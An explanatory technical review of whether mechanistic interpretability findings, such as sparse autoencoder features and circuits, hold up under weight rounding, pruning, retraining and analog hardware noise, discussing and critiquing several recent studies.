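# Whether circuit and feature findings survive weight noise and retraining

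## What are circuit and feature findings, and what could upset them?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Most findings in the field concern either features, the properties of an input that a network represents internally, or circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out some task. Researchers usually establish a finding on one trained network with one set of tools. Whether it would also hold for a slightly altered copy of that network, or for a second network with the same design and training data, depends on what has changed and on what counts as the same finding.

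### Weights, activations and features

Training sets a neural network's weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The network uses these weights to compute other values, called activations, from each input. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. For each position in the text, the model keeps a running sum of activations called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this sum and adds to it the output of its attention heads, which move information between positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

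A list of 1,000 activations is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and most interpretability work assumes that features correspond to directions in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes this assumption as a sum. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activations are $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the features' directions. Only the step from strengths to activations is assumed to be linear, so the strengths may depend on the input in complicated ways.

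The definition of "feature" is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they called it slightly circular and warned against settling on a definition too early. Under that definition, a supposed feature that disappears when the network is retrained may never have been a feature.

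A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model could plausibly use many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The possible number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Using them causes interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), following Elhage and colleagues, defines as occurring whenever two feature directions have a nonzero inner product.

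In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, five features share two dimensions, and their directions form a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present with strength 1, a reading along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent, and a reading along either of the two far directions gives −0.81. Setting negative values to zero removes the −0.81, and a small negative offset can remove the 0.31 too. This works while few features are present at once. If both neighbours of an absent feature are present, their contributions add up to 0.62, which is much harder to tell from a weak but real signal.

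### Sparse autoencoders

Under superposition a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated properties, so looking at neurons one by one does not reveal the features. Researchers therefore train a separate network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a large collection of activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of strengths,

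$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from a constant $c$ and a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

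The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the second penalty, the SAE could copy its input and learn nothing interesting, because it has more directions than the activation vector has entries. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of each direction, stops the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each input.

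The set of directions $d_i$ is the SAE's dictionary, and each entry is an SAE feature. Each feature is an estimate of something in the network, but it also depends on the size of the dictionary, the value of $\lambda$ and the SAE's particular training run.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the about 34 million entries in their largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and it responds more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The direction also affects the model's behaviour. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when Anthropic's researchers strengthened the direction, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

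### Circuits, ablation and patching

A list of features doesn't show how the network computes or uses them, so researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, feed-forward blocks or SAE features, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a part of this graph that accounts for a particular behaviour.

The simplest way to test whether a component belongs to a circuit is ablation, which means removing the component's output and measuring how the model's predictions change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ablated an SAE feature that responds to apostrophes by subtracting it from the residual stream. The score of the token "s" fell most, as one would expect of a feature that helps the model write "let's". To remove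 a component's output, an analyst can replace it with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Rai and colleagues explain why the choice matters. If a component's outputs all lie on a circle, their average is the centre, a value the rest of the network has never received. A drop in performance may then come from the unusual replacement rather than the loss of the component.

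Activation patching avoids some of this by taking the replacement from a related input. It involves three runs of the model:

- In the clean run, the prompt is "The capital city of France is" and the model predicts "Paris".
- In the corrupt run, the prompt names Italy and the model predicts "Rome".
- In the patch run, the prompt is again the one about France, but one component receives the activation it had in the run about Italy.

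*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) defines a component's importance as the result of the patch run minus the result of the clean run. If the model's raw score for "Paris" exceeds its score for "Rome" by 4 in the clean run and by 1 after the patch, the component's importance on this prompt is −3. The analyst can also patch a clean activation into the corrupt run. Patching in the corrupt activation shows whether the behaviour needs the component, while restoring the clean one shows how far that component alone can bring the behaviour back. To find a circuit, the analyst averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the components or connections that pass a cut-off.

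The best-known circuit in language models, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), continues repeated patterns using two attention heads in different layers. For example, a text might contain the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reach another "D". The earlier head has copied into each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "urs" records that "D" preceded it. At the second "D", the later head, called the induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. The rule is the same for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues could define induction heads by a test on random ones. They show the model a random sequence twice and check that the head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and that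 its output raises that token's score (copying). The definition does not depend on where the head is in the network.

### Four sources of change

A finding of either kind can come out differently for four reasons, and an experiment that mixes them is hard to interpret.

The network may be the same one the researchers studied except for small errors in its weights, caused by physical noise or by rounding the weights to fewer bits to save memory. To isolate the effect of such errors, Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, changes only the model's weights and keeps the SAE, the text and the layer fixed, so any difference in an SAE feature's behaviour must come from the weights.

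Weight error is unavoidable on analog hardware. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that store each weight as a conductance, the ease with which current flows through a tiny device, and multiply by passing currents through a whole grid of these devices at once. No device holds exactly the intended value, because programming noise remains after the chip has written a weight, read noise varies over time, and some conductances drift, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. An explanation worked out on a digital model might therefore fail to describe its analog copy. The problem is worse for what Geoffrey Hinton called mortal computation, in which, as *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him, the learned weights are useful only on one specific piece of hardware.

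The SAE may come from another seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, while the model and its activations stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the order of a dictionary's entries is arbitrary. Shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way renumbers the features but doesn't change them or the function the SAE computes. Feature 12 in one dictionary therefore has no special relation to feature 12 in another, so a comparison has to begin by matching features between the two.

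These two sources are easy to confuse. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), which studies the compression of stored activations, distinguishes two tests. The frozen-SAE test runs the altered activations through the original SAE and compares its responses. The retraining test trains a new SAE on the altered activations and looks for the old features in it. If a feature is missing from the new SAE, the alteration may have removed it, or a second training run may have missed it even without the alteration. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison with an SAE that differs from the original only in its seed.

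Retraining the model itself from a new seed is a larger intervention, because every weight ends up different. Even so, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the smallest change one can make to training, compared with changing the data, the size of the network or the training objective. The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks develop the same features and circuits, even when their training differs in these ways.

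Finally, the analyst may change the method while the network stays the same. They may ablate with zeros instead of averages, replace exact patching with a faster approximation, or change the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues argue on these grounds that a circuit is a product of the whole procedure and not of the model alone. They count the sample of prompts as part of the procedure, since the same component can matter a great deal on one prompt and little on another.

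### Four levels of sameness

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses in which training a network twice may give the same result. The two trained networks agree in function if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They agree in algorithm if they reach those outputs by the same steps, such as the same sorting method. They agree in representation if their activations contain the same information, such as each word's position in the text. They agree in implementation if their individual components do the same specialised jobs, so that an induction head in one has a counterpart in the other. Agreement at each level is usually a matter of degree.

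Two networks can give the same answers on every input while using different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the task of deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to $n$ exactly once. For $n = 3$, the list 3, 1, 2 passes and 1, 2, 2 fails. One network can sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3. Another can check for duplicates, because a list of three numbers chosen from 1 to 3 without repeats must include all three. Many different circuits can also carry out the same algorithm, and one circuit can have more than one algorithmic description.

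Two networks can also represent the same information with every feature in a different direction. Elhage and colleagues explain that one can apply an arbitrary invertible transformation to a set of activations and build its inverse into the weights applied to them. The outputs stay identical, but each feature's direction changes, so a dictionary from the original network would be useless on the transformed one.

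How easily a finding can be falsified depends on its wording. "The third head in layer five is an induction head" is a claim about one component, so it would be false of a retrained model whose induction head was somewhere else. "The model continues repeated text by means of an induction circuit" would still be true of that model, because it describes an algorithm.

### Three yardsticks

Directions are usually compared by cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their inner product is 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Paulo and Belrose pair off the entries of two dictionaries so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They count a feature as shared if it has the same partner by its encoder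 direction and by its decoder direction, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance in a space of many hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. Cosine similarity makes sense only if both directions belong to the same activation space, so it means little between two separately trained models until their spaces have been aligned.

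Firing patterns do not have this limitation, because researchers can record how strongly two features or neurons respond to the same text wherever they are. The measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two responses rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated. For example, a bridge feature might respond to the tokens "the", "famous", "Gate" and "Bridge" with strengths 0, 0, 2 and 6. The table shows three possible outcomes after a disturbance, with Duan's labels for correlations above 0.9, from 0.5 to 0.9, and below 0.5.

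| Strengths after the disturbance | Correlation with 0, 0, 2, 6 | Duan's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 3 | 1.00 | survived |
| 0, 2, 2, 4 | 0.87 | degraded |
| 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0.41 | damaged |

In the top row, the feature has lost half its strength but still gets a perfect score because correlation ignores scale. A later component that responds only when the strength reaches 4 would no longer respond.

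Circuits are sets of components or connections, so a natural way to compare two of them is Jaccard overlap, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one analysis finds the connections a, b, c and d and another finds b, c, d and e, they share three out of five, and the overlap is 0.6. Two circuits of ten connections each that share five score only 5/15, or 0.33. The score also depends on size, so a circuit of ten connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of twenty scores only 0.5. Two circuits with little overlap may still both reproduce what the model does, so Méloux and colleagues also report the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

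## Do features survive when a model's weights are rounded?

Many people run language models with rounded weights to save memory. Rounding is also a convenient way to study weight error in general, because the analyst knows the exact error in every weight and can roughly double the errors by removing one bit from each weight.

### How rounding changes a weight

Duan used the simplest method, round-to-nearest quantization. It gives each output channel of a weight matrix (all the weights that feed one output) its own evenly spaced grid and moves every weight to the nearest point on it. With $b$ bits, a weight $W$ becomes

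$$\widehat{W} = s \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}(W/s),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |W|}{2^{b-1}-1}.$$

Here $s$ is the grid spacing, the maximum runs over the channel, and "clip" keeps the result within the range that $b$ bits can store.

Suppose the largest weight in a channel is 0.70 and another weight is 0.23. At 8 bits, each step is 0.70/127, or about 0.0055. The 0.23 weight is 41.7 steps from zero, so it rounds to step 42 and becomes 0.2315, an error of less than 1%. At 4 bits, each step is 0.70/7, or 0.1. The same weight is 2.3 steps from zero, so it becomes 0.2, an error of 13%. A weight of 0.04 in the same channel would become zero.

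### Survival from 8 bits to 4

Duan applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and to Gemma-2-2B, which is about 30 times larger. Duan rounded the weights of the attention and feed-forward blocks. For each model, Duan ran the original and rounded versions on the same Wikipedia text (200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma) and passed the residual stream at one layer through the same published SAE. A feature again counts as surviving if its correlation between the two runs is above 0.9. As a check, Duan compared the original Pythia with itself and got a correlation of 1 for every feature.

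The table gives the results as percentages. Weight error is the average error in Gemma's weights relative to their size.

| Bits | Weight error | Gemma survived | Gemma degraded | Gemma damaged | Pythia survived | Pythia degraded | Pythia damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 99.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 81.3 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 86.3 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 62.4 | 36.6 | 1.0 |
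| 5 | 10.0 | 27.7 | 66.4 | 5.9 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 12.4 | 32.9 | 54.7 | 14.5 | 47.8 | 37.7 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits leaves nearly every feature intact, but the number that fail rises steadily as precision drops further. Most of the features that fail at 6 bits still loosely follow their original pattern. More than half of Gemma's features fall below a correlation of 0.5 only at 4 bits.

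These percentages cover only features that fire on more than one token in a thousand. That leaves 7,144 of the 16,384 entries in Gemma's dictionary and 5,688 of the 32,768 in Pythia's. A feature as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge one would probably fire too rarely on general text to be included.

### Why weak features go first

Duan explains the losses as a contest between a feature's signal and the disturbance that rounding adds. A simple model makes this concrete. If a feature's original strength varies from token to token with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and rounding adds an unrelated error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the correlation between the old and new strengths is

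$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\sigma_e/\sigma_x)^2}}.$$

With an error of size 1, a feature that varies by 10 has a correlation of 0.995, while a feature that varies by 1 has a correlation of only 0.71. Under this model, the correlation falls to Duan's survival threshold of 0.9 when the error is about half as large as the feature's variation, and to the damage threshold of 0.5 when the error is 1.7 times that variation.

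The data fit this account well. Duan sorted the features into quarters by peak activation, the highest strength each feature reached in the original model. At 6 bits, the share of features that survived on Gemma rose from 5% in the lowest quarter to 92% in the highest, and on Pythia from 13% to 96%. Duan also trained a classifier to predict survival using only statistics of the original model. Given one feature that survived and one that did not, it ranked the survivor higher 97% of the time on Gemma and 92% on Pythia. An analyst could therefore guess which features are at risk before rounding the weights.

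It is harder to tell which statistic the classifier's predictions depend on most. The classifier used rarity, average strength, peak strength, and the ratio of peak to average, all on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of a ratio is the difference of two logarithms, so the ratio adds no information, and many combinations of coefficients on the three strength measures give the same predictions. Duan therefore warns against interpreting the coefficients individually. Rarity at least does not seem to make features more likely to fail, because features that fired often failed more than features that fired rarely.

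If weak signals are the problem, other kinds of weight error should harm the same features. Duan tested this with magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Removing about 17% of the targeted weights in each model raised perplexity roughly as much as rounding to 6 bits did. The sets of features that failed under the two treatments had a Jaccard overlap of 0.86 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma, where unrelated sets of the same sizes would score about 0.24 and 0.37. On Gemma, pruning made 61% of the features fail and rounding 49%, so 0.79 is about the highest overlap possible, and practically every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

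This is good evidence that vulnerability depends more on the feature than on the kind of damage, and it gives some reason to expect the same ranking of features by vulnerability under the random errors of analog hardware. It is weaker evidence about how many features would fail.

### The cut-off and the layer

The headline survival rates depend heavily on the correlation cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, Duan reports that 80% of features survive with a cut-off of 0.80, 62% with 0.90 and 44% with 0.95. For Gemma at 6 bits, the median correlation is 0.903, just above the 0.90 cut-off, so "only 51% survive" and "the typical feature keeps a correlation of 0.90" describe the same result. At 7 bits, Gemma's median is 0.950, so a cut-off of 0.95 would have lowered the survival rate from 81% to about 50%.

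The experiment doesn't establish 0.9 as the point where a feature stops being useful. An analyst who wants to know roughly which texts activate a feature could probably accept 0.85, but a monitor that raises an alarm above a precise activation strength might fail even at 0.95.

The choice of layer matters even more. The Pythia figures above come from layer 4, and Duan repeated the measurement at layer 2 of the same rounded model. At layer 2, 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits and 95% at 5 bits, compared with 62% and 38% at layer 4. Duan presents this as confirmation that survival falls with bit-width. It does fall at both layers, but the gap between the layers is as large as the effect of removing two or three bits. The gap could arise because rounding errors from more blocks have entered the residual stream by layer 4, or because the two layers have different SAEs. Duan's data cannot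 separate these causes.

In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors build up in Qwen3-32B, a much larger model with 64 blocks. They rounded its weights to a 4-bit format called NVFP4 and tracked the difference between the original and rounded activations from block to block. The error each block added tended to point against the error carried over from earlier blocks. Over the first 48 blocks, this opposition cancelled about half of what the new errors would otherwise have added to the squared size of the total error. A copy of the model with random weights showed almost no cancellation, and its final error was 5.5 times as large, although its weights had lost about the same accuracy. When Chen and colleagues removed the opposition in blocks 17 to 48, the final error relative to the size of the activations nearly tripled.

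Training therefore gives a network some protection against weight error, even if no one trained it to tolerate rounding. Pythia-70M has only a few blocks, so results from it may not show how fast features decay with depth in a large model.

### Does perplexity miss the damage?

Duan mainly argues that perplexity can look fine while features degrade. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. When Duan rounded Gemma's weights to 7 bits, its perplexity improved by 5.6%, although 19% of the features had degraded. The improvement appeared again in five separate text samples.

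The baseline casts doubt on this result. Duan's unrounded Gemma has a perplexity of 458.5 on separate blocks of 256 tokens, and 46.4 with a 2,048-token window that slides along the text. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports a perplexity of 8.7 for the same model on the same dataset, and 54.0 after magnitude pruning has removed half its weights. Even by the sliding-window figure, Duan's intact Gemma predicts text about as badly as a copy with half its weights missing.

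Duan attributes the high value on separate blocks to the loss of context at the start of each block. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes that a sliding window usually gives a better score because the model sees more of the preceding text. But lost context explains only part of the high value, since the score with the long window is still five times the published one.

Results from a related study suggest a cause specific to Gemma. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) also used 256-token contexts and also found an odd perplexity for unpruned Gemma-2-2B, 410, which it attributed to context length. It reported 17.7 for Llama 3.2 1B and 64.2 for Gemma 3 1B, while Taylor and McCoy measured 10.2 and 10.8 for these two models in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Llama's perplexity was thus less than twice the published value, Gemma 3's was six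 times and Gemma 2's was 47 times. If short contexts were the main problem, all three models should have been affected to a similar degree.

One possible explanation is a missing marker at the start of the text. In many models, attention heads learn to direct much of their attention to this marker when they aren't needed. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that a one-word change to a Gemma 7B prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further to the activations of other tokens when they left the marker out. In the forum post *Bad test results using lm-evaluation-harness*, a user named smart-liu traced terrible scores for Gemma 7B to the same omission. Duan's paper does not mention the marker, and no one appears to have rerun the experiment with and without it, so this explanation remains a guess.

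If the guess is right, the missing marker affects the survival rates as well as the perplexities, because Duan extracted Gemma's features with the same pipeline that produced the perplexity of 458.5. Without the marker, small errors may spread more widely through the model and make its features look more fragile than they are.

Duan's correlations are weak evidence of this. Going from 8 to 6 bits increases the error in the weights fourfold. Under the simple model of signal and error above, the median correlations imply that the disturbance to a typical feature also grows about fourfold at layer 2 of Pythia, but only doubles on Gemma, because it is already large at 8 bits. Something on Gemma turns even very small weight errors into sizeable disturbances. Layer 4 of Pythia falls in between, at about threefold, so a faulty set-up is not the only possible reason.

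The improvement at 7 bits is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a model that predicts this badly may get slightly better with almost any small change. Duan suggests that rounding may act as a mild regularizer but does not establish a mechanism. On Pythia, perplexity got worse with every bit removed, by 1% at 8 bits, 2% at 7, 15% at 6, 71% at 5 and 371% at 4. Someone watching perplexity would have noticed trouble at 6 bits, but the 2% rise at 7 bits, where 14% of the features degraded, would have been easier to overlook.

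A model that still works normally provides better evidence for the broader claim that predictions can hold steady while a model's internals shift. Chen and colleagues found that rounding Qwen3-32B to 4 bits lowered its average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 percentage points and raised its perplexity by 2 to 4%. Yet the activations from which the model computes its final token scores rotated by about 12 degrees, and its top choice for the next token changed at 8 to 13% of positions. Chen and colleagues attribute the small effect on the output to the geometry of the last step, which disturbs the scores of the highest-ranked tokens least. They did not examine SAE features, so their results show that internals can change with little effect on the output, without showing which features change.

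Perplexity can also hide differences in what models can do. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 quantized models to define 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, one model's perplexity rose by 47.6% and it lost 43.6% of its definitions, while another's perplexity rose by 44.7% and it lost only 3.6%. A rise that large is a sign of damage, but it's a poor guide to how much knowledge the model has lost.

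### Using an old SAE on a pruned model

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to keep using the original one after compressing a model. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested whether this works on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They used Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by its size times the size of its inputs, to remove half of the weights they targeted. Then they compared the original SAE with a new one trained on the pruned model.

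The original SAE and the new one performed about equally well. One test replaces the attention output at layer 12 of the pruned Gemma with the SAE's reconstruction and scores how well the model's predictions are preserved, with 1 as a perfect score. The original SAE scored 0.85 and the new one 0.82. Gupte and colleagues also pruned the original SAE itself and found that removing a quarter of its weights reduced its performance only slightly.

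Borobia and colleagues likewise found that SAEs trained before pruning reconstruct the pruned model's activations well. On Gemma 3 1B, the published SAE missed 1.1% of the variation in the original model's activations and 2.4% after Wanda had removed half the weights. Magnitude pruning at the same level raised the figure to 7.7%. They conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their existing SAEs, at least up to moderate sparsity.

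The reported perplexities make that advice doubtful. The Gemma 3 model whose activations the SAE reconstructed so well had a perplexity of 34,020, so it had practically stopped working as a language model. If reconstruction barely suffers even then, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the SAE's features still mean what they did before rounding.

These results are compatible with Duan's. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector as a sum over many features, so it can do this accurately with a somewhat different mix of them. Gupte and colleagues and Borobia and colleagues show that the old dictionary still describes the pruned model's activations. Duan measured whether a given entry in the dictionary still fires on the same words.

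### Do rare features really survive better?

Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the original and pruned versions of three models and looked for matching features. They counted two features as a match if they were each other's nearest neighbour and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 30% of the weights removed, 67% of the features in Gemma 3 had a match after Wanda pruning and 52% after magnitude pruning. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 79% and 21%. Rare features had matches much more often than frequent ones. After magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

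The match rates are probably high because Borobia and colleagues trained the SAEs for the original and pruned models from the same seed, seed 0. Both SAEs began with the same random directions, so some of the matches may be directions that training hardly moved. SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds shared only 1 to 4% of their features by this measure, and it would be strange if pruning a model changed its features less than retraining the SAE did.

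Borobia and colleagues instead take the gap between the two rates as proof that they were measuring real effects of pruning. To settle the question, they would need to match SAEs across models and across seeds at the same time.

The same flaw could produce the advantage of rare features. Training a TopK SAE mainly updates the features that are active on the current token. A rare feature therefore receives fewer updates and may stay closer to its starting direction in both SAEs, which would make it seem to have survived pruning.

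Duan's experiment avoids this weakness by using one frozen SAE throughout, and it also finds that frequent features fail more often under both rounding and pruning. This agreement makes the direction of the effect fairly credible, but the size of the effect in Borobia and colleagues' results is much less credible.

Compression does not necessarily spare rare knowledge. In Singh and colleagues' tests, all eight of the small models they compared lost more of the definitions of rare words than of common words. How often an SAE feature fires is not the same as how often a word appears in English, and knowing a definition may also depend on many weak features at once.

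### From features to causes

A correlation between firing patterns doesn't show whether the rounded model still uses a feature in the same way. For example, a later layer might be little affected by a good deal of noise in a feature. Duan suggests testing steering and safety audits of rounded models next.

Borobia and colleagues attempted a causal test under pruning. They took the 100 features that matched best between the original and pruned models and the 100 that matched worst, removed each one in turn, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The two groups' effects were within 1.2% of each other in every model. They conclude that a feature's survival does not indicate its importance.

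Reconstruction error probably explains the result. To remove a feature, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. Their SAEs missed between 35 and 41% of the variation in the unpruned models' activations, and this alone would change the predictions a great deal. Each SAE also uses only 64 of its 9,000 or more features on any token, so removing any given feature usually changes nothing. If they compared the outcome with the untouched model, as their description suggests, they mostly measured reconstruction error, which is the same for both groups. They could have found how much was left to explain by running the model on the full reconstruction, with no feature removed.

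Real deployments also tend to round more carefully than Duan did. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose rounded values that reduce the error, and Duan tested neither. Even without such methods, the error can differ between weights with the same number of bits. The 4-bit NVFP4 weights that Chen and colleagues used had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals, about the same as Duan's 5-bit Gemma, while Duan's 4-bit weights had 0.981. The 12% figure at 4 bits may therefore underestimate survival in the 4-bit models that people use.

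A few weights also appear to matter far more than the rest. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) uses ideas from circuit research to find the small fraction of weights that matter most for a task, then keeps those at 16 bits and rounds the others to 2 or 3. At 2 bits, this nearly doubled scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two rounded models with the same average weight error can therefore perform very differently on a task, depending on which weights have the largest errors. The experiment measured performance, so it doesn't show whether the rounded model produces its answers with the same circuit an analyst found in the original.

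## How noisy is analog hardware, and would features survive that noise?

Errors on analog hardware are partly random, unlike rounding, which changes every copy of a model in the same way and whose effects an analyst can calculate in advance. Analog errors differ between chips that hold the same model, and some change while the model runs. Engineers have measured these errors mainly to find out how much they reduce accuracy, but the measurements also allow a rough estimate of how the errors would affect a model's features.

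### How an analog array multiplies

A digital processor has to fetch a weight from memory before it can multiply by it. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, point out that this can take more time and energy than the arithmetic itself. An analog array leaves the weights where they are and multiplies in four steps:

1. Before the model runs, the chip writes the weights of a matrix into a grid of devices as conductances.
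2. For each input activation, a digital-to-analog converter applies a proportional voltage to one row of the grid.
3. Each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage on its row. The currents in a column flow into one wire and add up, which gives the sum of products that a matrix multiplication needs.
4. An analog-to-digital converter turns each column's total current back into a number.

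Suppose a column has two devices with conductances of 20 and 5 microsiemens, and their row voltages are 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The devices pass 2 and 1 microamps, so the converter receives a total of 3 microamps. Conductances cannot be negative, so many chips represent each weight as the difference between two devices' conductances.

A single array is too small for most of the matrices in a language model. Büchel and colleagues give typical array sizes of 256 to 1,024 rows and columns, while the matrices can have 8,192. The chip therefore splits a matrix across many arrays, converts each array's partial result to digital form and adds the results. In the design they assume, digital circuits also compute attention and the activation functions.

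### Errors that stay and errors that change

If the chip leaves the first device at 21 microsiemens instead of 20, the column delivers 3.1 microamps instead of 3 every time these inputs arrive. This is programming noise, the error that remains after the chip writes a device by repeatedly adjusting and reading its conductance. Read noise comes from fluctuations in the devices and circuits, so the same column might deliver 3.02 microamps on one use and 2.97 on the next.

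Drift is a slow fall in conductance. It especially affects phase-change memory (PCM), one of the main technologies for these chips. The chip can correct the part of the fall that is common to all devices by multiplying its outputs by a single number, but this doesn't correct the part that differs between devices.

The two converters add a different kind of error. Each has a fixed range and a limited number of levels, so it rounds values inside the range and cuts off values outside it. A wider range cuts off fewer values but makes the rounding coarser.

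| Error | Where it enters | Does it change between uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Input conversion | Voltages on the rows | No, the same input gets the same rounding |
| Programming noise | Stored weights | No, it stays until the chip rewrites the weight |
| Drift | Stored weights | Slowly, over minutes to years |
| Read noise | Stored weights | Yes, every time |
| Output conversion | Column currents | The rounding does not, but the converter also has some noise of its own |

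Programming noise turns the model into one particular altered network, which an analyst can study just as they would a rounded one. Read noise is harder to study because the same text produces slightly different feature strengths each time. When Duan compared the original Pythia with itself, every feature had a correlation of 1, but an analog chip compared with itself would score lower. If read noise gives a feature an error one third as large as the feature's own variation, two runs on the same chip have a correlation of only 0.9, which would barely meet Duan's cut-off.

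### What device noise does to language models

Büchel and colleagues simulated programming noise using measurements from a 64-core IBM chip with PCM devices. They gave every weight an independent Gaussian error, which was generally larger for larger weights. Even weights near zero got some error, so the smallest weights had the largest errors relative to their size. They ran each benchmark with ten draws of the noise, each representing a different chip.

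The table shows average accuracy in percent. The retrained versions were trained with the noise-aware method described below, and their results also include the effect of 8-bit rounding by the converters.

| | Phi-3-mini, nine benchmarks | Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, nine benchmarks | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no noise | 70.0 | 79.9 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Original, PCM noise | 62.0 | 58.5 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
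| Retrained, no noise | 68.4 | 76.2 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Retrained, PCM noise | 66.2 | 71.4 | 40.9 | 30.8 |

The original Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score also varied by about 8 points either way from one noise draw to another. Two chips programmed with the same weights can therefore behave quite differently, so an analyst who has checked an explanation on one may need to check it again on the other.

Accuracy falls faster as the noise grows. In a separate test, the original Phi-3-mini averaged 62.9% with the measured noise, 50.1% with 1.5 times as much and 33.6% with twice as much. Accuracy also falls over time. When Büchel and colleagues added read noise and drift, the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was 43.5% one minute after programming, 40.8% after a day and 29.3% after a year. The model scored 52.9% on digital hardware, and guessing gives about 22%.

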